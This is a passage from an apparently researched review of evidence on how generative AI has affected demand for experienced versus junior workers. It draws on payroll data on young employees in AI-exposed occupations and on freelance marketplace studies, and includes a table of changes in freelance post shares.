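This split does not appear in Qiao and colleagues' data on freelance web development up to 2023, where experienced developers gained no more than others. This may be partly because AI can do nearly all the work on a small, simple website, leaving little difficult work for an expert. The growing value of reputation in coding jobs fits the prediction better, but changes in how freelancers apply could also explain it.

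The growth in machine-learning posts fits neither effect well, because it came mainly from clients wanting new products. Autor and Thompson treat new kinds of work as a separate source of demand for expertise, and note that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in specialties that did not exist in 1940. They also warn that the people who benefit from new expertise are usually not those whose skills have lost value. For example, an experienced copywriter can't easily become a machine-learning engineer.

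None of the studies in the table compares experienced machine-learning freelancers with beginners. Experience may well help, because a client building its first AI product would have trouble judging a beginner's work.

### Younger and older employees

The evidence that experience helps is stronger for employees than for freelancers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records for millions of American workers, and an August 2026 update extended the study to June 2026. By then, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of people the same age in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

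*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the revision, reports that employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations after November 2022 and grew by about 10% in the others. That left employment in the more exposed occupations 19% lower relative to the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). In data up to July 2025, the gap was 15%.

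The losses were mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. In occupations where they use it more to complement their work, employment was flat or rising, particularly among experienced workers. This finding is closer to the claim about experienced freelancers in complementary skills than anything in the freelance data is.

The results don't fully match Autor and Thompson's theory. They expected lower pay for junior engineers and possibly more of them. In the payroll records, which cover many occupations exposed to AI, employers hired fewer young people while base pay changed little. That looks more like a fall in demand for beginners than an increase in the number of people able to do their jobs.

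Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at using written knowledge, such as textbook material, but less good at what people learn through practice. Employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely heavily on written knowledge and rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely more on practice.

The researchers call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which is hard to reconcile with Iscenko and Curto Millet's explanation that higher rates caused it. It also remained when the researchers controlled for exposure to rate increases.

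Other studies of employees have had mixed results. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who also found a decline in junior employment. A research note from the same lab (2026) cites Johnston and Makridis, who found that employment rose in sectors more exposed to AI. It also cites Tucker, who found less hiring of young workers in exposed industries right after ChatGPT's launch but notes that some of the trends may have started earlier.

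Wang and colleagues found that senior positions in American job postings were more exposed to AI on average than junior ones, and that hiring for them adjusted earlier. From the third quarter of 2023, about 71% of the change in senior postings' exposure came from employers shifting to different kinds of senior jobs. For junior postings, changes in the tasks within similar jobs also mattered. Experienced employees may have kept their jobs while employers changed which experienced people they wanted to hire.

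### Why freelancers may fare differently

Experienced employees may owe some of their stability to already having a job. The gap among young workers came mostly from reduced hiring, which doesn't directly affect someone hired ten years ago. Freelancers have to win each new job, however long they have been working, so a fall in hiring affects both experienced freelancers and beginners.

Age is also a poor guide to experience on a marketplace. A 24-year-old may have hundreds of reviews, while a 50-year-old who has just left a publishing house may have none. The payroll study compares people at different stages of their careers, whereas most freelance studies compare people with different records on one site.

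Freelancing also differs from regular employment in training. A company that will need a senior programmer in five years may hire a junior one now, even if AI could do the junior's work, but a bakery owner who wants a website has no such reason to choose a beginner. *Upskilling with Generative AI* describes freelancers as lacking the training and mentoring that employees often get. If training were the only difference, we would expect beginners to lose work faster in freelancing than in regular employment.

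Clients have less reason to value experience than employers do. Much of what an experienced employee knows is about the company itself, such as why its old stock system fails every January. A freelancer who is new to the client lacks this knowledge, however good their record is elsewhere.

Freelance jobs are also easier to divide into tasks than salaried ones. Autor and Thompson give the example of a professional's travel receipts, which are hard to delegate because only the traveler knows what each expense was for. Tasks like this stay bundled with the rest of the job. But on a marketplace, a client can use AI for the routine part of a website and post a job for only the difficult part. A salaried developer whose routine work disappears can do other work for the same salary, while a freelancer is paid for fewer hours.

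Clients can easily compare prices because the bids for a job appear together. A smaller difference in quality between experts and other freelancers can therefore put pressure on experts' rates within weeks, whereas employees' base pay has changed little in more than three years. This is a reason to expect lower rates, but it doesn't show that they fell, and the two Freelancer.com studies found almost no change in how sensitive clients were to price.

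Established freelancers can more easily prove their skills to clients. Freelancers in *Upskilling with Generative AI* said they had learned real skills from AI but had no credible way to demonstrate them, a problem the researchers call "invisible competencies". A newcomer who has become a capable programmer this way still has an empty profile, while an experienced programmer can point to finished projects. This may help explain why reputation mattered more in coding jobs even as AI made it easier to write code.

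### Did demand move toward experts in complementary skills?

The claim that demand moved toward experienced freelancers in complementary, or LLM-augmented, skills has weak support. It relies mainly on the finding by Teutloff and colleagues that posts for novices declined relative to unaffected work. Applying their estimates to the average mix of posts in their data shows how little changed:

| Share of posts | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
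|---|---|---|
| Complementary skills: novice | 8% | 8.1% |
| Complementary skills: veteran | 34% | 34.6% |
| Unaffected skills: novice | 9% | 10.3% |
| Unaffected skills: veteran | 30% | 30.4% |

(The "before" shares are averages for the whole period, so the changes are approximate.)

Novices gained about one percentage point in unaffected skills and almost nothing in complementary skills. Veterans' share of complementary posts rose by about half a point, which is too small for a freelancer to notice.

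The more recent evidence is no more conclusive. The two counts of Upwork posts from 2026 found opposite results, and neither separates complementary skills from other skills. Most of the studies that compare skills end in 2023, before coding agents could do much of an experienced programmer's work.

In Qiao and colleagues' data, experienced web developers did much better than experienced translators after ChatGPT's launch. Less experienced web developers also did better than less experienced translators, so the developers' advantage seems to have come from the skill they were selling rather than from their experience.
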